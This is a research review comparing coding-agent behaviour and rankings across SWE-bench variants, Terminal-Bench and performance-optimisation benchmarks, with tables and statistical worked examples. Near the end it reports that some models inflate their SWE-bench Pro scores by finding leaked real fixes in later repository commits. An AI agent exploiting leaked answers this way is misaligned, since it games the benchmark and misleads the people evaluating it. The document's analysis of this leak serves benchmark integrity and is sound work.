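### Successful and failed runs on two subsets of SWE-bench

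*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compares the trajectories of three agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. Lite is a 300-task subset of the original SWE-bench, so moving between Verified and Lite is a smaller change than moving to SWE-bench Pro. The paper counts each thought, action and result as a separate step, and checks whether the agent's patch changed every file that the gold patch changed.

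| Agent and dataset | Model | Average steps, resolved runs | Average steps, failed runs | Failed runs that changed every gold-patch file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Lite | Claude Sonnet | 61 | 80 | 79.8% |
| OpenHands, Verified | Claude Sonnet | 54 | 99 | 62.7% |
| SWE-agent, Lite | Claude Sonnet 4 | 158 | 178 | 81.4% |
| SWE-agent, Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 152 | 180 | 59.3% |
| Prometheus, Lite | GPT-4o | 87 | 136 | 72.5% |
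| Prometheus, Verified | Devstral Medium | 147 | 221 | 67.1% |

Prometheus had the largest change in the length of resolved runs, from 87 steps to 147. But it used GPT-4o on Lite and Devstral Medium on Verified, so the change may be due to the model, the dataset or both. The Prometheus results on Verified also cover only 346 of the 500 tasks.

OpenHands and SWE-agent are listed with the same model on both datasets, which makes them better evidence. SWE-agent's runs were almost the same length on both. OpenHands took slightly fewer steps on Verified than on Lite when it succeeded, and about a quarter more when it failed. Failed runs were longer than resolved ones in all six cases, but how much longer depended on the dataset. OpenHands's failed runs were 31% longer than its resolved ones on Lite and 82% longer on Verified.

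The three agents also differ in both scaffold and model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that the study therefore can't show whether SWE-agent's long runs are due to its scaffold.

Failed runs were less likely to find all the right files on Verified than on Lite. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that Verified's clearer tasks may expose weaknesses that are hidden in Lite. A simpler explanation is that Lite includes only tasks whose gold patch changes a single file, while some Verified tasks require changes to several, and an agent that found two files out of three would count as having missed. SWE-agent also resolved 67% of Verified but only 57% of Lite, so its failures on Verified are the hardest third of that dataset, and those tasks may well involve more files.

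### Recognising a configuration by its habits

Within SWE-bench, agents have habits consistent enough across tasks to identify the agents by. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, trained a classifier on ten agents' patterns of actions. It identified the agent behind a new trajectory 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Claude 4, for instance, stood out for reading one file after another.

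*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) tested whether recognition still works when the projects or programming languages change. It analysed 143,209 trajectories from 125 configurations on SWE-rebench. A rule-based program sorted every tool call into categories such as searching, reading, editing and testing.

For the test across projects, they summarised each configuration's behaviour in eight numbers. Four describe how much of the agent's activity goes to exploring the project, reading files, editing non-test code and running tests. Two describe how evenly its actions are spread over the action categories and how often it switches between them. The last two describe how often it reviews its changes after the final edit and how often it stops without a passing test after editing. The profile leaves out the number of actions, the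 names of the tools and whether the agent resolved the task.

They then split the 413 Python repositories in half and calculated a profile for each of 111 configurations in each half. When they matched every profile in one half to the most similar profile in the other, the two belonged to the same configuration 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. When they used only the four numbers for the mix of actions, the rate was 62.6%, so the order of the actions and the way a run ends also help to distinguish configurations.

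Differences between scaffolds don't explain this result, since the rate was 85.5% among the 107 configurations that used the same general-purpose scaffold. The sorting program is imperfect, though. On a sample of 500 actions, its main category agreed with the consensus of six language models 82.4% of the time. If it consistently misclassified one agent's commands, that agent could become easier to recognise.

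A more serious caveat, which Badertdinov and Golubev stress, is that the configurations did not all attempt the same mix of tasks. Suppose one model attempted mainly tasks from early 2025 and another mainly tasks from 2026. If the newer tasks require more testing, the second model's profile would show more testing in both halves, and the two models could be told apart even if they had identical habits. The 85.1% may therefore partly reflect which tasks each model attempted.

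The test across languages avoids this problem because all 16 configurations attempted the same 111 tasks, in Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript, five times each. Badertdinov and Golubev built a profile of each configuration from three of the languages and looked for the closest match among the profiles from the other two, and vice versa, for all ten ways of dividing the languages. The closest match was the right configuration 90.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The rate varied a good deal between divisions, and the lowest was 56.3%.

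These profiles used 12 numbers, each measured relative to the other agents. For example, if reading made up 20% of the average configuration's actions on a task and 25% of one configuration's, that configuration's value for the task was +5 points. This removes effects that a task has on all agents equally. The result therefore shows that agents keep their differences from one another across languages, but the absolute amounts of reading or editing could have changed a great deal.

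Both tests also use only SWE-rebench, where all tasks were collected the same way and have the same kind of description. Two halves of the same dataset should contain similar tasks on average, so they differ much less than SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro do.

### How large the differences between configurations are

An agent's actions vary between attempts at the same task, so some differences between configurations could be chance. To check this, Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of configurations on shared tasks. The two configurations in a pair used the same scaffold and had resolve rates within one percentage point of each other. For each pair, the researchers counted how many of six measures differed by a statistically significant amount. The measures included the number of actions, the share of exploration and the number of test runs.

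As a control, repeated runs of a single configuration were split at random into two groups, as if the groups came from two different agents. This was done 100 times for each member of each pair. Any differences between the two groups must be due to chance, since the configuration and the tasks are the same.

| Measures with a significant difference | Two configurations with similar resolve rates | One configuration, runs split in half |
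|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 100% | 30.5% |
| At least 2 of 6 | 100% | 6.4% |
| At least 3 of 6 | 96.7% | 0.8% |

A difference on a single measure is weak evidence, since such differences appeared in almost a third of the control comparisons. Differences on three or more measures were common between configurations and almost never due to chance. The control compared repeated runs on the same tasks, so it doesn't show that the differences would persist on other tasks.

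Settings can change an agent's behaviour as much as switching models can. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from the lowest setting they tried to the highest, the average number of actions rose from 31 to 54, and the share of runs in which it reviewed its changes after the final edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. The scaffold also affects behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool in a general-purpose scaffold and 92% in Claude Code. A comparison of an agent's behaviour on two datasets therefore has to use the same scaffold and effort setting for both, or it will have the same flaw as the Prometheus comparison.

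### Changing levels and stable differences

Agents can change their behaviour between datasets and still be recognisable. Suppose 30% of agent A's actions on one dataset are tests, compared with 20% of agent B's. On a second dataset, where the tasks need more editing, the shares fall to 18% and 12%, but A still tests more than B.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30% | 18% |
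| Agent B | 20% | 12% |
| Average | 25% | 15% |

A's share is 5 points above the average on the first dataset and 3 points above it on the second, while B's is below average on both, so their shares relative to the average distinguish the two agents on either dataset. Someone who used raw shares to recognise A on the second dataset would mistake it for B, because A has 18% there and B had 20% on the first. Comparing those two raw shares could also lead someone to conclude wrongly that B tests more than A.

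*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares how many steps a model takes before and after further training on coding tasks. The median run got shorter on both datasets, falling from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. But the trained model's median on DeepSWE was almost the same as the untrained model's on Terminal-Bench 3.

Some habits carry over between datasets more than others. Gupta and colleagues describe their behavioural signatures as stable across benchmarks, and they give figures for 22 models on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. A rank correlation calculated from those figures measures how similar the models' order is on the two datasets, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. It is 0.94 for the arrival point, so models that reach a fix late in the run on one dataset also tend to do so on the other.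 For backtracking, it is only 0.58, so the models' order differs more between the datasets.

Opus 4.6 had the fourth-highest backtracking rate of the 22 models on SWE-bench Verified and the second-lowest on SWE-bench Pro. On Verified, every Claude model backtracked more than every GPT model, with rates of at least 4.2% for Claude and at most 2.8% for GPT. On Pro, the two families overlapped, at 0.4% to 1.1% for Claude and 0.3% to 1.6% for GPT. Some of these changes in rank may be chance, because most rates on Pro are so low that a few edits could change the order. Even so, a researcher who studied only Verified would have reported a clear difference between the two families that does not hold on Pro.

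## Do the habits that go with success stay the same?

Researchers who compare successful and failed runs often turn the differences into advice. Because failed runs tend to be longer, Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest stopping runs early to save computation. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, suggest flagging runs that start editing too soon. Such rules work on a new dataset only if long runs or early edits are also associated with failure there. For advice to change an agent's habits to work, the recommended habit must also help cause success.

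### Run length and task difficulty

Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from 19 agents, which combined eight scaffolds with 14 models. Almost every agent attempted all 500 tasks once, which allowed two comparisons.

The first compared, for each agent, the runs that resolved a task with the runs that failed. Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents resolved, so task difficulty could explain the gap.

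The second comparison was between agents that resolved a task and agents that failed the same task, which was possible only for the 416 tasks with both outcomes. On these tasks, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 263 tasks (63%). Holding task difficulty constant reversed the association between run length and success.

This doesn't show that longer runs help, because stronger agents may take more steps. The agents differed greatly in strength. Changing only the model within the SWE-agent scaffold shifted the resolve rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. Comparing repeated runs of the same agent on the same task would be cleaner, but the dataset has only one run for each agent-task pair.

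The result may also depend on which agents are in the sample. Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions on a set of 110 tasks, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. If newer models are stronger and take fewer actions, a study of current agents could again find that shorter runs go with success.

A run can also be long because the agent got stuck. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 runs on SWE-bench Verified in which SWE-agent failed because of the quality of its edits. The agent made repeated, confused attempts at a fix in 52.9% of the longest quarter of these runs and 10.5% of the shortest quarter. According to the paper, the agents probably ran longer because they were floundering, not the reverse. In another 10% to 11% of runs, regardless of length, the agent wrote a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it, so a rule that stops long runs would do little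 to prevent those failures.

### Early editing and validation

Two runs of similar length can involve very different behavior. On a Django task that needs a one-line change, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36, both in SWE-agent. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

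Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at how 19 agents spend their steps. Agents that made their first edit later tended to have higher resolve rates (a correlation of 0.68), as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation (0.50). Those that spent more of their first ten steps on editing tended to have lower resolve rates (−0.78).

The agents attempted nearly the same tasks, so task difficulty can't explain these correlations, but the strength of the models could. Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately and resolved 15.1% of the tasks. An agent with Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model, waited until step 9.4 on average and resolved more than 78%. The two models differ in many other ways, and 19 agents are too few to separate the effect of a habit from the effect of the model. The scaffold Trae with the model Doubao-Seed-Code was also an exception to the pattern, since it spent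 only 0.1% of its steps on validation and still resolved 78.5% of the tasks.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that these habits barely varied with the size of the gold patch in six of the agents. Strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation whether the change was small or large, and weak agents spent 12% to 19%. This makes it plausible that the same agents would also validate more on another dataset, but it doesn't suggest that validation would be as closely linked to success there.

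### How pooling datasets can reverse an association

Combining several datasets might seem a good way to find habits that go with success in general. But it can produce an association that is the opposite of the one in every dataset. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 18 of 20 resolved (90%) | 64 of 80 resolved (80%) |
| Dataset B | 32 of 80 resolved (40%) | 6 of 20 resolved (30%) |
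| Both together | 50 of 100 resolved (50%) | 70 of 100 resolved (70%) |

Short runs do better than long runs by 10 points in each dataset, but long runs do better by 20 points when the datasets are combined. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because 80 of the 100 long runs come from dataset A, which is easier. Giving each dataset equal weight avoids the problem here, with short runs averaging 65% and long runs 55%.

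### Tasks that agents tend to resolve

Shayanfar and colleagues pooled five datasets to find which properties of a task or a patch go with success. For each configuration, they sorted the runs into bins by properties such as how much of the directory tree the gold patch reaches, and compared resolved with unresolved runs. They measured each association with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

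Suppose an agent resolves 60 of 100 tasks with narrow changes and 40 of 100 tasks with wide changes. If width made no difference, one would expect 50 resolved and 50 unresolved tasks in each group, so each of the four counts is off by 10. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = 4 × 10² / 50 = 8

With two outcomes, V is the square root of χ² divided by the number of runs:

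V = √(8 / 200) = 0.2

In this simple case, V equals the 20-percentage-point gap between the two resolve rates. With more bins or unequal groups, it is only a rough guide to the size of the gap. V also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether wide changes go with success or failure.

All seven Spread, Novelty and Centrality indicators had a statistically significant association with the outcome in all six configurations, with V between 0.14 and 0.35. The table gives three of them and two measures of the agent's behaviour.

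| Configuration | Entropy of the gold patch | Radius of the gold patch | Fan-in of the changed modules | Files changed, relative to gold patch | Files opened, relative to agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
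| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Resolved runs tended to have lower Spread and Centrality in every configuration. Their Novelty was more often at either extreme, while that of unresolved runs was more often in the middle, where a patch both adds and deletes code.

Agreement among six configurations is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one model, but weaker evidence that it holds in each dataset, because all six attempted the same pooled tasks. FEA-Bench supplies 56% of those tasks, and the statistical tests don't adjust for the mix of datasets. FeatureBench has very large gold patches and has proved hard for agents, so including it could make wide changes correlate with failure in the pooled data even if width made no difference within any single dataset.

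In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) found a similar pattern for Spread in 45,769 other tasks, drawn from SWE-rebench and a second training collection, SWE-smith. A single agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, had attempted each task 4.8 times on average. They trained a statistical model to predict whether the agent would ever succeed from properties of the gold patch, the repository and the task description. Given one task the agent had resolved at least once and one it had never resolved, the model rated the first as easier 86% of the time. The strongest signs of failure were many deleted lines, many separate blocks of edits, and large gaps between those blocks.

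Al-Haque and Johnson also pooled their two collections and split the tasks at random, so tasks from one repository could appear in both the training and the test data. The statistical model may therefore have partly learned which repositories are hard. The grammar and length of the task description predicted little, but this doesn't mean that the description's content is unimportant, since Kim and colleagues had lowered resolve rates by removing information from descriptions.

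Some small, local changes are also very hard. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, every agent failed on 55 of the 500 tasks, and 12 of these require changing at most ten lines in a single file. In one of the 12 tasks, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution each time a user saves and reloads it on certain screens. The gold patch changes three lines so that the program saves the original resolution. The best agent found the right file but tried instead to stop the resolution from doubling, by editing four other files.

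### The size of successful patches

How patch size relates to success depends on the configuration. Of Claude Opus 4.6's successful patches, 54% changed about as many files as the gold patch (0.8 to 1.25 times as many). The share was 41% for Sonnet 4.6, 17% for Haiku 4.5, and about 20% for the Qwen configurations. Between 60% and 70% of the Qwen configurations' successful patches changed more than twice as many files as the gold patch.

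Cramér's V doesn't show this difference. For the number of files, it is 0.23 for Opus and 0.24 for the 27B Qwen model, yet one model's typical successful patch is close in size to the gold patch and the other's is much larger. The models also ran in different scaffolds, and each configuration resolved a different set of tasks, so the contrast isn't necessarily due to the models.

In the pooled data, patches smaller than the gold patch were generally more common in unresolved runs than in resolved ones. But on FeatureBench, Opus's successful patches were also commonly small, so a reviewer who treated a small patch as a warning sign would flag many successes there.

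### Editing the right functions on Lite and Verified

Majgaonkar and colleagues report results for two datasets separately, which avoids the pooling problem. They checked whether each patch changed every function that the gold patch changed.

| Agent | Lite, resolved runs | Lite, failed runs | Verified, resolved runs | Verified, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 26.6% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 14.9% |
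| SWE-agent | 33.5% | 24.8% | 27.9% | 13.8% |
| Prometheus | 21.3% | 18.0% | 31.9% | 16.1% |

On Verified, successful runs were about twice as likely as failed ones to change all the right functions. On Lite, the gap was much smaller for SWE-agent and absent for OpenHands. Someone who studied OpenHands only on Lite would have found no link between changing the right functions and success.

On both datasets, successful runs changed every file in the gold patch more often than failed runs did, but the size of the gap differed here too. For OpenHands, it was 14 points on Lite and 31 on Verified. Both gaps are wider on Verified, perhaps because it includes multi-file tasks, which Lite excludes. At most a third of successful runs changed every function in the gold patch, so agents often find a different fix that passes the tests.

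### Failure patterns on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench's tasks are less like SWE-bench Verified's than SWE-bench Lite's are. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by seven models in three scaffolds on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. For each failed run, human annotators worked from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6 to identify the decisive error, the one that led to the failure.

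The decisive error came early, at a median of step 7 in runs with a median length of 27. In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository's directory failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built the site in the wrong place and saw the first error message at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

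Acting on an unverified assumption like this one was the most common cause of decisive errors (30.7%), followed by missing knowledge (24.0%) and neglect of a stated requirement (14.9%). Once a run could no longer succeed, agents spent the most steps repairing the wrong problem. This behaviour dominated the rest of the run in 24% of failures and accounted for 39% of all steps after that point.

Wrong diagnoses also occur on SWE-bench. On the 12 small tasks that no agent resolved, the best agent always found the right file, but in ten cases it misjudged where in the program's design the fix belonged, often treating a symptom instead of the cause. Zhao and colleagues used different categories, so the two studies can't show whether wrong diagnoses are equally common on both datasets.

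*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it uses the same definition of a mistake for 565 runs on SWE-bench tasks and 1,851 on Terminal-Bench.

| | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance that a step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
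| Runs that still solve the task after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

Mistakes tend to follow mistakes on both datasets. Failed runs also tend to end with a step that looks correct on its own, as 84.1% did across the two datasets. But recovery from mistakes differs greatly between them, and a mistake is a much stronger sign that the run will fail on Terminal-Bench than on the other dataset.

Zhao and colleagues' figures are consistent with the low recovery rate on Terminal-Bench. They report that 71% of successful runs (about 433 runs) contained at least one error. Every failed run also contained an error, so about 27% of all runs with an error succeeded.

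Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In a software repository, a failing test can expose a mistake that the agent overlooked, whereas terminal tasks often provide no such check. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the feedback on the same tasks. The runs also came from existing collections with different mixes of models and scaffolds, and some of the gap may reflect harder tasks.

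On Terminal-Bench, error messages and similar signals appeared in about the same share of successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Part of this gap may come from the way Zhao and colleagues counted, because they included only responses made while recovery was still possible. In a typical failed run, that period ended around step 12, before the first visible sign of trouble at around step 16, whereas successful runs have no such cut-off.

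### Testing more and succeeding more

The evidence conflicts most clearly on the habit of testing, even within SWE-bench Verified. *Inside the Scaffold* cites a study of five agents in which writing tests early correlated strongly with success, and Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that validate more do better. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found no such pattern among six models in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of the tasks and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and resolved 63.4%.

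In runs where agents wrote test files, they ran those files an average of 6.45 times when they failed the task and 4.82 times when they resolved it. Hard tasks probably lead agents to test more, just as they lead to longer runs, so this difference isn't evidence that testing causes failure.

Only an experiment can settle whether more testing helps. When Chen and colleagues told four models to write more or fewer tests, no model's resolve rate changed significantly. *ExecCritic* (2026) reports that adding a source of tests improved GPT-5.6's score by 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but by only 0.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Shayanfar and colleagues similarly warn that their results don't show that telling an agent to write smaller patches would help.

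Successful runs can also contain bad habits. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 successful OpenHands runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks, partly by comparing each run with other successful runs on the same task. It classed 10.7% as lucky because the agent had, for example, retried blindly or skipped verification. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. Developers often train new models on successful runs without checking how the agent reached the solution, so the new models may learn these habits.

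## Do rankings of agents survive a change of dataset?

Someone choosing between agents can ignore a drop in scores on a new dataset as long as the agents' ranking stays the same. GSO and SWE-fficiency allow a good test of whether it does, because both consist of tasks in which an agent must speed up existing code, and eight public submissions appear on both leaderboards. Each submission runs a different model in the same scaffold, OpenHands. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rankings. The last column of the table shows the ranks under a modified scoring rule.

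| Model | GSO score | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency score | SWE-fficiency rank | SWE-fficiency rank, penalty capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 1 | 0.155 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 2 | 0.148 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 3 | 0.225 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 4 | 0.102 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 5 | 0.116 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 6 | 0.106 | 6 | 6 |
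| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 7 | 0.157 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 8 | 0.031 | 8 | 8 |

The usual measure of rank correlation is Spearman's ρ. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Claude Opus 4.6 is first on GSO and third on SWE-fficiency, so it adds 2², or 4, to the sum. GPT-5 is seventh and second, so it adds 25. The eight values of d² add up to 46, which gives

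ρ = 1 − 6 × 46 / (8 × 63) = 0.452

Of the 28 pairs that the eight agents form, 9 have opposite orders on the two datasets. GPT-5 is in 5 of those 9 pairs. The correlation among the other seven agents is 0.79.

With so few agents, the correlation is uncertain. Two unrelated rankings of eight agents would have a correlation of 0.45 or higher more than 10% of the time.

### How the scoring rule affects the order

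GSO counts a task as a success if the agent's patch is correct and about as fast as an expert's, and gives no credit otherwise. SWE-fficiency gives partial credit. For each task, it divides the agent's speed-up by the expert's to get a ratio r, and then combines the ratios into a harmonic mean:

score = number of tasks / sum of all 1/r

The rule treats any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001. A task where the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum, while a task with a ratio of 0.01 adds 100.

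GSO's and SWE-fficiency's scoring rules can rank two agents in opposite orders on the same set of patches. For example, suppose agent A matches the expert's speed-up on nine tasks out of ten and achieves 0.01 of it on the tenth, while agent B achieves half the expert's speed-up on all ten. GSO's rule gives A 90% and B 0%. SWE-fficiency's rule gives A 10 / (9 + 100), or 0.09, and B 10 / 20, or 0.5.

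SWE-fficiency treats a patch that fails the tests as if the agent had changed nothing. If the expert made the code 100 times faster, a failed patch therefore gets a ratio of 0.01, even if it didn't slow the code down. Failed patches get the lowest ratios on the tasks where the expert sped up the code the most.

A few such tasks largely determine the SWE-fficiency scores. For each of the eight submissions, the ten worst tasks out of 498 make up 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum. One task makes up a third of the sum for Claude Opus 4.5, which still ranks first.

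Chen, Sun and colleagues tested how much of the disagreement comes from scoring by keeping the agents' results on each task and changing only the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | Rank correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Each dataset's own rule | 0.452 | 9 of 28 |
| GSO's rule on both | 0.762 | 6 of 28 |
| SWE-fficiency's rule on both | 0.238 | 11 of 28 |

The rankings agree much better when GSO's scoring rule applies to both datasets, so differences in scoring explain part of the disagreement. But agreement gets worse when SWE-fficiency's rule applies to both, so using the same rule isn't enough. This is probably because a handful of tasks decide each ranking under SWE-fficiency's rule, and the two datasets have different tasks.

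The last column of the first table fits this explanation. It still uses the harmonic mean but raises every ratio below 0.5 to 0.5, so no task can count more than twice as much as one on which the agent matched the expert. GPT-5 drops from second place to fifth, and the top four agents are in the same order as on GSO. The rank correlation with GSO's official order, calculated from the table, rises to 0.905, and only three pairs of agents are in the opposite order.

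Chen, Sun and colleagues used the cap to test how sensitive the ranking is and don't recommend 0.5 as the correct value. Other caps might produce less agreement. Still, the rankings on the two datasets seem to differ more because of how heavily a rare, severe failure counts than because of which agents usually write the fastest code. A company that can't tolerate such failures might therefore prefer the official SWE-fficiency order.

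### How large a difference has to be

Some reversals in rank are not meaningful because the agents' scores were too close to show which was better. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 28 GSO tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 27, so a difference of one task determined which came second. If two agents are equally good, they have an even chance of swapping places on the next dataset.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined how often the difference between adjacent submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboards reflects more than chance. They used the published results of 254 submissions on four versions of the benchmark, and compared each submission with the next one down by an exact McNemar test. This test uses only the tasks that one agent resolved and the other didn't, and calculates how likely coin tosses would be to split them at least as unevenly.

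On SWE-bench Verified, for a typical pair of agents ranked next to each other in the top thirty, there were 61 tasks that only one of the two solved. One agent solved 31 of these and the other solved 30, so their totals were one task apart. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, the split would have to be at least 39 to 22, a gap of 17 tasks or 3.4 percentage points.

The test separated none of the 29 pairs of adjacent submissions in the top thirty on Verified. Those thirty submissions span only 8.8 percentage points, and the top two both resolved 396 tasks. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and scores ranging from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test separated 14 of 23 adjacent pairs. So the test can detect differences, but the leading submissions on Verified are too close together for it to separate them.

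Failing to find a difference between two agents doesn't show that they are equal. Tests could often distinguish submissions that were further apart in the top thirty. Of the 435 pairs, 194 differed significantly when tested individually, and 41 still did after a strict correction for the number of tests. Each submission had only one run, so Liu and colleagues could not account for how much an agent's score varies from run to run.

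Adding more tasks of the same kind would do very little to separate the top agents. The top ten all resolved the same 285 tasks and all failed another 51, so only 164 tasks distinguish them. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would take about 26,000 similar tasks to make a typical gap between adjacent leading agents statistically significant. They recommend publishing groups of similar agents instead of strict ranks, and their main rule divides the top thirty into three groups.

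Speed measurements are also noisy because the same patch can run at different speeds on different machines. Chen, Sun and colleagues ran the experts' reference patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The patches still met the dataset's qualifying conditions in all 12 runs for 39 of GSO's 102 tasks, 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498, and only 11 of the 140 in a third dataset, SWE-Perf. The median SWE-Perf reference patch made the program just 0.03% faster, compared with more than 50% on the other two, so a ranking of agents on SWE-Perf could easily reflect timing noise.

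A reversal is convincing only if one agent clearly leads on the first dataset and the other clearly leads on the second. The reversal between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro doesn't meet this standard. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 19 GSO tasks and GPT-5 on 7, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But GPT-5's lead on SWE-fficiency comes from a few tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro moves ahead when the penalty is capped.

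In OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Gemini scored 6 points higher on DeepSWE. Fable's lead is far too large to be due to chance, but Gemini's could be, because it amounts to about seven of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The scores therefore show that Fable's lead disappeared on DeepSWE, but not that Gemini is better there.

### A reversal caused by leaked fixes

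Gupta and colleagues averaged their scores over five runs, which makes them more precise than scores from a single run. In their results, two models from the same developer, Qwen3-Coder Next and Qwen3.6 27B, appear to reverse order from one dataset to another. The table gives each score with its 95% margin of error.

| Dataset | Qwen3-Coder Next | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.4% ± 1.8 | 76.2% ± 1.7 |
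| SWE-bench Pro, public version | 57.8% ± 1.6 | 51.4% ± 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro, later commits removed | 43.4% ± 1.6 | 49.7% ± 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 38.9% ± 4.5 | 56.0% ± 4.6 |

Qwen3.6 27B leads Qwen3-Coder Next by 4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 17 on Terminal-Bench 2, but trails it by 6 on the public version of SWE-bench Pro. Margins this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who saw only the first two rows might conclude that Qwen3-Coder Next is better suited to larger changes.

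The third row rules this out. When Gupta and colleagues removed the later commits that leaked the real fixes, Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14 points and Qwen3.6 27B lost fewer than 2. The ranking then matched the one on the other two datasets. They attribute 18.1 points of Qwen3-Coder Next's original score and 2.6 points of Qwen3.6 27B's to the leak.

When told to study a file's history before editing it, with the fixes still in that history, Qwen3.6 27B rose to 66.8% and Qwen3-Coder Next to 64.5%. So the two models' ranking on the public version depends on how often each one looks through the history, which has little to do with how well it repairs software.

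The leak also distorts the broader ranking. Gupta and colleagues give scores for 17 models with and without the later commits. From these scores, the rank correlation between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro is 0.67 with the public version of Pro and 0.84 with the cleaned one. Most of the increase comes from Qwen3-Coder Next, which falls from third place to last on Pro. But Claude Opus 4.6, which ties for first on Verified, falls from fourth to eighth on Pro, further from its Verified rank.

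The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers changed some prompts and settings between datasets. For example, they used the default settings for Qwen3-Coder Next on Verified but set its sampling options explicitly on Pro. These changes don't affect the comparison between the two versions of Pro, which were meant to differ only in the projects' history.

### A reversal that leaks probably don't explain

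The same study contains a larger reversal. Four of its models ran on both SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, in the same scaffold:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, public version | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% ± 1.3 | 72.6% ± 3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.1% ± 1.3 | 68.8% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.5% ± 1.5 | 61.3% ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.4% ± 1.6 | 74.5% ± 3.5 |

The three Claude models rank in the same order on SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, as four Claude models did on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in R&D World's table. GPT-5.5 moves from last on SWE-bench Pro, 9 points behind Claude Opus 4.8, to first on DeepSWE, 13 points ahead of it.

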